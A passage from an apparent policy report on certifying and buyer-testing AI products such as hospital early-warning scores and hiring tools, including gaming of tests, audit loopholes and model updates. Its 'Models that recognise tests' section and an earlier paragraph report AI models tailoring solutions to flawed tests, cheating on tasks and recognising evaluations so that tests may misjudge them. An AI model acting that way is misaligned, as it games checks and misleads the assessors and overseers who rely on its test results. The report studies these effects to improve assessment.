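| The tool has a certificate | 29% |
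| It passed at the first attempt | 10% |
| It passed after one refusal | 50% |
| It passed after four refusals | More than 99% |

Buyers need the record to tell these certificates apart. It would also greatly reduce what providers gain from applying a second or third time.

The record would need to give the version of the system and the reason for each refusal. Otherwise, a provider that fixed a fault and reapplied would look the same as one that only looked for an easier certifier. The record should also start when the provider applies, because a list of refusals alone would miss weak applications that companies withdraw before a decision, as may have happened with the FDA's private reviewers.

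The EU has part of such a system. The AI Act bans parallel applications, and Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they refuse. This should make shopping around harder for the few AI systems that need a notified body, but it does not give a hospital the history of the product it is considering.

### Preparing for the test

Providers can use a public rubric to learn what buyers want. This can improve products, since a company that learns hospitals insist on a way to undo updates may build one. But the company may instead just write a procedure the week before its bid is due. A rubric is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if its higher scores require results, such as the provider restoring the earlier version while hospital staff watch.

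Certifiers have the same problem, because providers can read the standards that certifiers apply. Companies need to know what the law or the buyer expects of them, so the requirements should not be secret, but the test cases need to be hard to predict.

A provider can accurately report its results on a fixed set of test cases and still mislead buyers. Suppose a company has 20 versions of an early-warning score, each of which catches 80% of deteriorations, and tests them all on the same 246 patients who deteriorated. Each result has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so if the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average. The company can publish that figure and sell that version, but the version will still catch 80% of deteriorations in new patients. Versions of the same product usually make similar mistakes, so the overstatement would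 be smaller in practice.

A company can game an assessment by training its system on the test cases or on close copies of them. AI systems that write software can also fit their work to the test without anyone at the company intending it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, given a programming task with known flaws in its scoring, tailored much of its solution to the test set. This was a single task, but it shows why a good score on a familiar test may be weak evidence of how well a system will do other work.

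Assessors can make their test cases less predictable in three ways.

| Type of test | Why it is harder to tune to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test that the assessor reuses | The provider never sees the cases | The cases can leak, and outsiders cannot check them for mistakes |
| Fresh test for each assessment | The cases did not exist when the provider built the system | It costs more, and one year's test may be harder than the next |
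| Buyers' own varied tests | The provider would have to prepare for many different tests | Each test may be too small to give a clear answer |

A certifier that reports exact scores reveals a little more about its secret test with each attempt. A provider can change one thing, apply again and learn whether the change helped. After enough attempts, it will have tuned its product to cases it has never seen. The certifier can slow this down by limiting attempts and reporting only a pass or fail with a general reason, but this makes it harder for a provider with a legitimate complaint to challenge the result.

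Fresh tests suit early-warning scores well because hospitals admit new patients every day. A certifier could require the provider's final version in March and test it on patients admitted from April to June. Fresh tests of hiring tools take longer, since a hospital may need a year to find out which of its new nurses do well.

Buyers' main advantage over a certifier is that each can test a system privately and in its own way. A provider can study one certifier's methods, but preparing for the records and routines of several hundred hospitals would probably cost more than improving the product. The advantage disappears if every hospital uses the same consultant's test. Small hospitals would have to pool their results to get enough cases, and they should report every result, because otherwise the provider will quote only the best ones.

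### Buyers that want to say yes

A buyer can undermine its own assessment without the provider's help. Suppose a hospital's chief executive has already announced a new early-warning score, but the product gets only 60% on a rubric with a pass mark of 70%. The raters could move accuracy (weight 30) and alerts (weight 25) up by one level each, and each change might look like a reasonable second thought. Together, the changes would add 13.75 points, enough for the product to pass.

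Someone with no stake in the project could score the same evidence again without seeing the first scores. Two hospitals could do this for each other at little cost, as a small version of Gujarat's repeat checks.

Buyers can also avoid an assessment by deciding they do not need one. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must repeat the audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

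The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, although US regulators have long used ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

The employer decides whether its tool falls under the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A hospital that ranks nurses by computer but tells its recruiters to give the interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it does not need an audit. Nobody outside the hospital can easily see how much weight the recruiters actually give the ranking.

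In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some used no automated hiring tool and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The study's title refers to an outsider's inability to tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

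Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to stop using their tools or to decide that the law did not cover them. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues saw signs that the dirtiest factories under the old system were similarly less likely to submit an audit. Published audits can therefore make a market look better than it is, even when every auditor is honest.

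In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance documents, the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. Nobody had yet proved these potential breaches, but the gap suggests that the department was missing many cases.

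The comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025) said the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. As a result, many applicants did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had little reason to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and also criticised complaint handling and the accuracy of the department's compliance checks.

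The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* suggests that New York's law was too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Stricter enforcement would not fully solve that problem, because inspectors cannot penalise an employer whose tool is exempt. New York could make employers document and register their exemptions, as the EU does with providers, to give inspectors at least a list of tools to check.

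Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Employers cannot avoid the ban by skipping an audit, but applicants may struggle to prove discrimination without the data an audit would have produced.

The problem in New York could arise with certification as well as buyer self-assessment, because the law required an independent auditor but the buyer still decided whether the auditor started work.

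### The allegations against Delve

An auditor can also sign a report without doing the work. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused the start-up Delve of helping to produce such reports. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security and privacy audits. These include audits for SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor describes how a company protects its customers' data, and for certification under ISO 27001, a security management standard.

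*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, reports a whistleblower's allegations that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds allegations that different companies received identical reports and that some of the audit firms were unaccredited. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

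Delve's explanation, that the reports share a template, is plausible for part of a report. Two companies that use the same password system may need almost the same description of it. But the results should differ, because the auditor will have examined different employees, dates and computers at each company. If two reports contained the same sample and exceptions, a template would be a poor explanation. An investigator could settle much of the dispute by comparing the auditors' working papers with the customers' records.

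Buyers can check the reports they receive before the outcome is known. A hospital can ask the audit firm whether it issued the report, what its staff tested and whether they found any exceptions. For an ISO 27001 certificate, it can also look up the certifier's accreditation. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable for it, so these questions could be worth asking even about a well-known provider.

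A sham audit can also distort a buyer's own assessment. If a hospital's rubric gives full marks for data security to any product with a SOC 2 report, a product with a sham report will get full marks too. The hospital's own test of the product's accuracy would be unaffected, but few hospitals can inspect a provider's security themselves.

### Models that recognise tests

The most capable general-purpose models, which can plan and carry out long tasks, may pick up signs that they are being tested and act differently, which can distort the test. An early-warning score, by contrast, turns measurements into a number the same way in a laboratory as on a ward.

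Some of the clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. One of its tests looked at alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of the runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

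Anthropic put the share at about 29% of transcripts for an earlier model in the same series, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure how fast the tendency is growing. The firm Neo Research also found it in other companies' models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

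If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an assessor can underestimate how often it breaks rules. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 30% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of the assessor's runs, the assessor will measure a rate of 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30%, or 6%. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate there is 30%. Running ten times as many tests would make the 6% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30%.

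A model that suspects a test may still behave as usual, so the 96% figure does not show that AISI's results were wrong. The evidence on whether such suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in 7% when the instructions included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

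OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the test was measuring changed the results substantially, while telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. A wrong description of what was being measured moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

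The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. An assessor therefore cannot correct for test recognition by subtracting a standard amount, because it may make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. A certifier would have to measure this effect for each model, and perhaps for each kind of task.

A model's ability to recognise tests affects certifiers and buyers alike. A hospital that gives a model 50 obviously invented patients may get no better evidence than a laboratory would. But the hospital also has a record of the model's behaviour in real work, which a certifier usually lacks before a product goes on sale. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to directly track how behaviour differs between tests and real use. A buyer could do the same on a small scale by having staff review a random sample of completed tasks each month and comparing the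 error rate with the one in the provider's test report.

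## What a model update does to an earlier assessment

A test result describes the version of a system that was tested. If the provider replaces an early-warning score in May, a hospital's March test results describe a product it no longer uses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns hospitals not to assume that evidence for one version of a model also supports a modified one. Many updates change very little, so the old evidence may still be a good guide, but the hospital needs a way to check whether it is.

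### What can change, and who can see it

A system can behave differently even if its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stay the same.

| What changes | Example | Who can see it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider retrains an early-warning score on newer records | The provider |
| Underlying general-purpose model | A developer replaces the model inside a program that drafts discharge letters | The model's developer, and the program's provider if the developer announces it |
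| System instructions | Someone rewrites the standing instructions that tell the model to list every allergy | Whoever wrote them, usually the provider |
| Connected tools | The program gains access to laboratory results | Whoever connects the tool |
| The buyer's data | The laboratory starts returning blood counts an hour later | The buyer |
| The way staff use the system | Nurses begin to ignore alerts at night | The staff, and managers who look for it |

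A certifier learns of these changes only if someone reports them or the certifier checks again. Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose system a notified body has assessed must tell that body about planned changes that could affect conformity, but this duty does not cover changes in a laboratory's schedule or nurses' habits.

An update to one product can also affect another. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and an early-warning score uses that estimate to set its alert threshold. The first program's provider recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The early-warning score now receives different estimates from those its maker tested it with, so its alerts may get worse even though it hasn't changed. Each provider sees only its own product, and the hospital could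 notice the problem only if someone there remembers that the two programs are linked.

### How long an assessment stays current

Suppose a provider releases a new version every u months, each version goes live at once, and an assessor needs T months to judge it. If T is less than u, each version runs for T months before its assessment is ready and u − T months afterwards, so the live version has a current assessment for (u − T)/u of the time. If T is at least as long as u, the live version never has a current assessment, because the next version will have replaced it by the time the assessor finishes.

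| New version every | One-month assessment | Three-month assessment | Six-month assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 92% | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 83% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 months | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 month | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The provider can restore full coverage by holding each version back until the assessor approves it, but buyers receive every improvement T months late. With quarterly versions and a six-month assessment, the provider will have finished two newer versions by the time one reaches hospitals, and the assessor will always have two assessments under way. Security fixes would also arrive late, which could leave hospitals exposed to a fault that attackers already know about.

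The calculation assumes that every version needs a full assessment. If only one in four quarterly updates needs one, and the earlier verdict can safely be applied to the others, a six-month assessment covers 50% of the time instead of none. Coverage therefore depends on the definition of a significant update as much as on the assessor's speed. A loose definition would also raise reported coverage without any more testing.

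### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

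Schnurr points out that the EU's general guide to product rules lets companies doing a new assessment reuse earlier tests of anything the change does not affect. The guide also lets them treat a software update as maintenance if it does not affect compliance, so many security fixes could probably be released immediately.

Schnurr illustrates the difficult cases with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs at a retailer. If the retailer starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

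- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly.

The first three matter especially to buyers, because whoever makes a substantial modification legally becomes the system's provider. A retailer that did this would have to carry out the conformity assessment. Under the 2026 amendments reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the original provider would have to help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. Few retailers could carry out the assessment even with this help, so a buyer should ask which settings it can change without taking on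 the provider's duties.

Official guidance is late. In November 2025, the European Commission said it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published them since. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out, the one on quality management. Providers therefore have no agreed measure of how far accuracy can change before an update affects compliance.

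The exception for planned changes is also vague. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the description of those changes must be. A provider might write that it will "retrain the model regularly to maintain accuracy" and then treat almost any later version as planned. A notified body could reject such a description. But under internal control, the provider writes the plan and decides whether an update fits it, with no outside check before release.

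Small updates can also add up to a large loss of accuracy, even when none looks substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of small changes amounts to a large one, while keeping routine updates outside the regime. The research series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. The periodic review is still a good idea and would limit what companies gain from that definition.

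Strict rules can also discourage useful updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell AI devices whose models never change. The certificate still matches the product, but the model's accuracy can decline as patients and medical practice change. The Commission's proposed reform would let manufacturers agree on plans for updates in advance, as they can in the United States.

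### Plans agreed with the FDA

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) specifies updates that a company can make to a medical device without a new submission, once the FDA has authorised the plan. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself, take on new uses or switch freely to another model.

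Fibresolve is a program that checks CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised its first version with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, used the plan to release a second version.

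The planned change would add a second model that uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. If any of these are missing, the program uses version 1. The new version had to meet the original requirements for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Testing also had to show that neither measure was ten or more percentage points lower than in version 1.

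The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 and version 1 found 34. Among the other 217 patients, version 2 gave 26 false alarms and version 1 gave 29. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but version 2 passed because it only had to be not much worse than version 1.

Comparing each update with the version the FDA originally authorised is a good safeguard because it prevents the gradual losses in performance that a chain of 510(k) comparisons could permit. However, a ten-point margin is generous for a program that originally found only 41% of cases. The 300 patients were the same ones IMVARIA had used to validate version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, whose affiliations include IMVARIA, acknowledge that this was not a new external validation. Reusing these patients once may do little harm, but the results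 would become less reliable with each further version tested on them.

The updated product fell back to version 1 for 29 of the 300 patients because their lung capacity data was missing. A hospital that wants to know whether the update helped must therefore record which version produced each result.

Few new AI devices have such a plan, though counts vary. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 among radiology devices cleared in 2025. Those last two counts alone add up to 50, so the studies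 must have counted differently. Poor records may explain some of the gap, since the radiology study found that the FDA's database and its device summaries did not match for nine of 34 devices.

A plan doesn't guarantee that hospitals will hear about an update either. Eglovitch reports that about three-quarters of the plans described how the company would notify users. Of those, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% included writing to users directly. A hospital that files the instructions away after installation could easily miss the change.

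### Audits between releases

Management system certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, depend on yearly surveillance audits. A company that releases a new model version every month will release twelve between audits. If it starts skipping a safety check at a random point in the year, an average of six months will pass before an auditor has a chance to notice.

The certificate stays valid when the model changes because it does not cover the model's performance. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance under a written plan. The Commission must issue a template for that plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

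Reports of harm are a poor substitute for such monitoring. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because companies do not have to report one. If an early-warning score gradually misses more patients, each miss may look like an ordinary mistake.

### What a buyer can do about updates

Buyers have several ways to limit the damage from a bad update. Some do not work when the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the provider's computers and the buyer reaches it over the internet.

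| Tool | What it costs the buyer | What happens with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Missed improvements, and sometimes missed security fixes | Impossible unless the provider keeps the old version running |
| Notice of changes in the contract | Bargaining effort, and time to read the notices | Possible, but the provider may not know about changes by its own suppliers |
| Short repeat test | A stored set of cases and some staff time for every update | Possible before release only if the provider gives early access |
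| Monitoring of live results | Regular staff time and reliable records of outcomes | Possible if the buyer can record the results |
| Right to roll back | A possible fee for keeping the old version ready | Impossible once the provider has shut the old version down |

A hospital's own test stays valid for longer if the hospital keeps the same model version and its patients and routines stay much the same. But a hospital can keep a version too long, as the organisations still using Epic's first sepsis model in 2025 probably did. The hospital should therefore set an end date for using the version, and the contract should require the provider to supply security fixes separately if it can.

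The contract also needs to define what counts as a change, because the AI Act largely does not specify how companies in the supply chain should notify one another. A hospital could ask for 30 days' notice of any new model, instructions, connected tools or default settings, and immediate notice of emergency fixes. A provider that builds on another company's model should have to obtain the same notice from that company. A small hospital may not be able to get these terms.

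Testing an update can take far fewer patients than the original evaluation if the hospital runs both versions on the same cases. Suppose it has stored the records of 60 patients who deteriorated. The old version catches 48 of them and the new one catches 41. Of the nine patients on whom they disagree, the old version catches eight and the new one catches one. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. If the hospital had instead tested each version on a different group of 60 patients, equally good versions would show a gap this large about 14% of the time.

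With a hosted model, the hospital can save the old version's results and compare them with the new version's, even if the old version no longer exists. The comparison is less clear for programs that write text, because the same model can produce a different letter each time. Staff would have to generate several letters for each patient and grade them all. The hospital should also replace some of the stored cases every year so that the test still resembles its current patients.

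A hospital can also use stored cases to detect unannounced updates. An early-warning score should always give the same number for the same measurements. If the hospital runs 20 stored cases through the system every night and a number changes, somebody has changed the system. This check costs very little once a technician has set it up, but it doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

Monitoring can reveal problems that a test on old records would miss. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends monitoring whether the system works properly, how well it predicts and how it affects patients. The hospital should decide in advance how often to check, who is responsible and what results would lead it to investigate, recalibrate, roll back or withdraw the system. It might track missing blood counts, the number of alerts and how often nurses override them.

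Some of these figures reveal a change much sooner than others. Suppose a hospital has 500 ward admissions a month and the score normally raises an alert for 50 of them. If an update increases the number of alerts to 75, the nurses may complain within days. A fall in sensitivity takes longer to measure. If 5% of patients deteriorate, the hospital sees 25 cases a month and needs about two and a half months to measure sensitivity to within ten percentage points. With quarterly updates, the next version would arrive soon after the hospital had measured the last one. The measurement may also be misleading, because a successful alert can prevent the deterioration that would have confirmed it.

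If the hospital finds a problem, a right to roll back helps only if the old version still works with the hospital's current records. Rolling back can also reopen security holes that the update closed. If the provider of a hosted model has shut the old version down, the hospital may have to switch the score off and calculate NEWS by hand until a fix arrives, so it should make sure beforehand that the nurses still know how.

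### Speed of noticing and quality of judgement

Who notices a change first depends on where it happens. The hospital is best placed to notice a new blood test routine or a sudden surge in alerts. The provider knows first about its own updates, and a notified body may hear about a major one before any buyer. An outside assessor will usually be the last to learn of an unplanned decline in performance.

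Because buyers can act quickly, they may act on weak evidence. Suppose a score's true sensitivity stays at 80%, and the hospital rolls back whenever the monthly figure falls below 70%. With 25 cases a month, the figure will fall that low by chance in about 11% of months, so the hospital would have about a 75% chance of rolling back a sound product at least once in a year.

A certifier with records from 40 similar hospitals would have 1,000 cases from a single month and could measure average sensitivity to within about 2.5 points. It could be much more confident that the update had made the score worse. But it might take six months to reach a verdict, and the average could hide a serious drop in sensitivity at one hospital where, for example, blood counts arrive late.

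The buyer's advantage in speed also depends on monitoring, and many hospitals in the 2024 US survey did not monitor most of their models. At such a hospital, staff may use a faulty update for months before anyone connects the missed patients with the new version.

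## Ways to divide the work between certifier and buyer

A certifier can judge many questions once on behalf of all hospitals, while a hospital can see how a product works on its own wards. Most buyers will need both certification and their own assessment, so someone has to decide which party does which tests, who pays, and who is responsible if the verdict is wrong.

### The case for one central certificate

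In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for independent certification. They start by applying Akerlof's argument about used cars to AI companies. Companies that spend heavily on safety can't prove it, so buyers discount every company's claims equally. Investors have the same trouble. In a survey the paper cites of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices would probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

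They doubt that disclosure alone would help. Publishing a system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to anyone who might sue, so companies have a reason not to do it. A certifier could examine the weaknesses in confidence and give buyers a verdict they can compare with other verdicts.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed ten existing instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001 and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. None requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They propose a certificate with several tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence many companies already have, such as test results and incident records, and the higher ones would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes. A hospital with no data scientists could then ask for a certain tier when it invites bids.

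The proposal is weakest on those outcomes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves stress that results depend on who uses a system, under what conditions and with what oversight. A certifier would therefore need outcome data from hospitals already using the product, so it could not award a high tier to a new early-warning score. Many of the hospitals it would rely on also do little monitoring.

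They also point to the SOC 2 security audit, which became almost compulsory because large customers demanded it. This is good evidence that buyers can create demand for certificates, but weaker evidence that the certificates will be any good, as the allegations against Delve illustrate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that industry can capture certifiers, and they call for public-interest governance and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent verdicts.

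They also concede that a certificate may change little if buyers choose on price or convenience. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports a similar concern from interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The interviewees thought companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation, particularly liability rules.

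### The case for judgement by buyers

A hospital can test a product on its own patients, records and routines. Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different health systems, so no certifier could have recommended a single threshold for all of them. The silent trial that Patel and colleagues recommend would let each hospital find its own threshold.

The hospital can also decide which mistakes matter most. A hospital with a spare nurse at night may accept more false alarms than one without. The hospital bears the consequences of its decision and, unlike a certifier, receives no fee from the provider.

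The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports part of this argument, noting that assessors find it hard to predict how people will use an AI system in different settings. But it also describes how hard it is to build an evaluation that reliably measures what its designers intend it to measure, and a hospital writing its own rubric has the same problem.

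The main objection to leaving the work to buyers is that many lack the capacity to do it. Many independent hospitals do not check most of their models for accuracy. Supporters of local testing can reply that a small hospital doesn't need to repeat a full evaluation. It can find out when its blood counts arrive, run the score for a few months without showing it to clinicians, and reject a product that is clearly bad. This is a fair reply about accuracy, but a hospital cannot find security holes or examine training data this way, however many patients it has.

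### Conditions for outside assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, supports outside assessment but thinks governments could easily design it badly. In September 2026 it published eight factors it considers necessary for such assessment to work. CDT warns that a poor scheme could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

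Miranda Bogen, one of the authors, made a related argument in an interview with the technology newsletter The Deep View. Outside testers, she said, "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports four of the tools she had in mind. They apply to hospital software as well as to the frontier models under discussion:

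- Standards for measurement. Without them, two certifiers could count a model's predictions differently and publish figures that nobody can compare.
- Channels for reporting a failed check. Hospitals already using the product need to hear about it as well as the provider.
- A duty to fix the faults that assessors find.
- A clear division of responsibilities, so that the provider, certifier and hospital don't each assume that another is monitoring the product.

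A private certifier can withdraw its certificate but usually cannot force a repair. Buyers can add some pressure through their contracts. For example, a hospital's contract could let it stop paying for a score if the provider lost its certificate and did not regain it within 90 days.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about assessors who work inside frontier AI companies. They want assessors to have no other significant business with the company and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to use several assessors and encourage them to report their disagreements. This would also help buyers of ordinary software, because a single certificate can make a disputed judgement look settled.

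Even an assessor paid a flat fee hopes to be hired again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations, so they risk becoming financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess.

CDT is also worried about "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). These are rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers can't. If a certificate costs $300,000, a provider with 1,000 customers needs to recover $300 from each, while a start-up with ten customers needs to recover $30,000 from each.

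### When one certificate costs less

Suppose N hospitals each spend c on testing the same product, for a total of N × c. If a certifier instead does part of the work for a cost of C, and each hospital still has to do a share s of its own testing, the total is C + N × s × c. The certificate saves money once

N > C / ((1 − s) × c)

For example, if a certificate costs $300,000 and replaces half of each hospital's $20,000 full test, it breaks even at 300,000 / (0.5 × 20,000) = 30 hospitals.

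| Number of hospitals | Separate testing | Certificate plus half the local testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 30 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 100 | $2,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| 500 | $10,000,000 | $5,300,000 |

The number of hospitals needed for the certificate to break even depends heavily on s, the share of the work each hospital must still do itself. If s were 90%, the certificate would break even at 150 hospitals. If s were 20%, it would save money once 19 hospitals used it. A certifier can replace most of a hospital's security testing, but much less of the work of choosing an alert threshold.

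When a system is updated often, a certificate that was worth buying for the first version may not be worth renewing for every later one. Suppose the certifier spends $100,000 to reassess a new version, while a hospital can rerun its stored cases for $4,000. If the reassessment again replaces half of the local work, it saves each hospital $2,000, so 50 hospitals must use it to break even.

The formula assumes that every hospital would otherwise test the product properly. A certificate can't reduce testing costs for a hospital that does no testing, but it gives the hospital a better chance of avoiding a bad product, which may be worth much more than $20,000.

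### One large mistake or many small ones

Certification and self-assessment differ in the kinds of mistake they lead to, as well as in cost. To illustrate, suppose a provider offers a bad early-warning score to 20 hospitals, a certifier has a 5% chance of passing it, and each hospital testing alone has a 30% chance.

If all 20 hospitals follow the certifier, either all of them buy the bad score or none do, and the average number that buy it is one. If the hospitals judge separately, an average of six buy it, and the chance that all 20 do is less than one in a billion.

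| How the 20 hospitals decide | Average number that buy the bad score | Chance that at least ten buy it |
|---|---|---|
| They follow one certificate | 1 | 5% |
| They test separately | 6 | 5% |
| They all use the same rubric and the provider's data | 6 | 30% |
| They require a certificate and also test separately | 0.3 | 0.2% |

Certification is clearly better on average in this example, but the averages don't reflect that separate tests can make a mistake easier to discover. When six hospitals accept a bad score, about 14 others reject it, and any of the six that hears about the rejections can look again, whereas if a certifier passes the score, the hospitals may have no reason to doubt it until patients are harmed.

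Separate tests lose that advantage when hospitals apply the same rubric to the same provider's report, because they will tend to make the same mistake. Hospitals make mistakes more often than the certifier does, and a shared mistake affects many hospitals at once, as a certifier's would. Even if only ten of the 20 hospitals share a rubric and report and the rest test independently, the chance that at least ten buy the bad score rises from 5% to 30%.

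Requiring both a certificate and a local test works best in the table, because a bad score has to get past two assessors. This depends on hospitals continuing to test carefully after they see the certificate. If staff relax and their false-pass rate rises to 80%, 16 of the 20 hospitals will buy a bad score that was certified by mistake. Requiring both also blocks more good scores. If the certifier and the hospital each wrongly reject 10% of good scores, and their mistakes are unrelated, the hospital will miss out on 19% of them.

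### Five ways to combine the work

Hospitals, certifiers and insurers can divide the work in several ways. They differ most in who has something to lose from a wrong verdict.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who tests | Who answers for a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate with published evidence | The provider, which can recover the cost in its price | The certifier, then the hospital for local questions | The provider, and the certifier where a contract or national law allows a claim |
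| Pooled testing by buyers | The hospitals in the group | The hospitals, or an assessor they hire | Each hospital, for its own decision to buy |
| Clearinghouse that assigns auditors | Providers, through a common fee | Accredited auditors | The auditor, to its overseers, and the provider for its product |
| Certification of the hospital | Normally the hospital | The hospital, while a certifier reviews its procedures | The hospital |
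| Certification tied to insurance | The provider, through its premium and any audit fee | The insurer or an auditor | The insurer up to the policy limit, and the provider beyond it |

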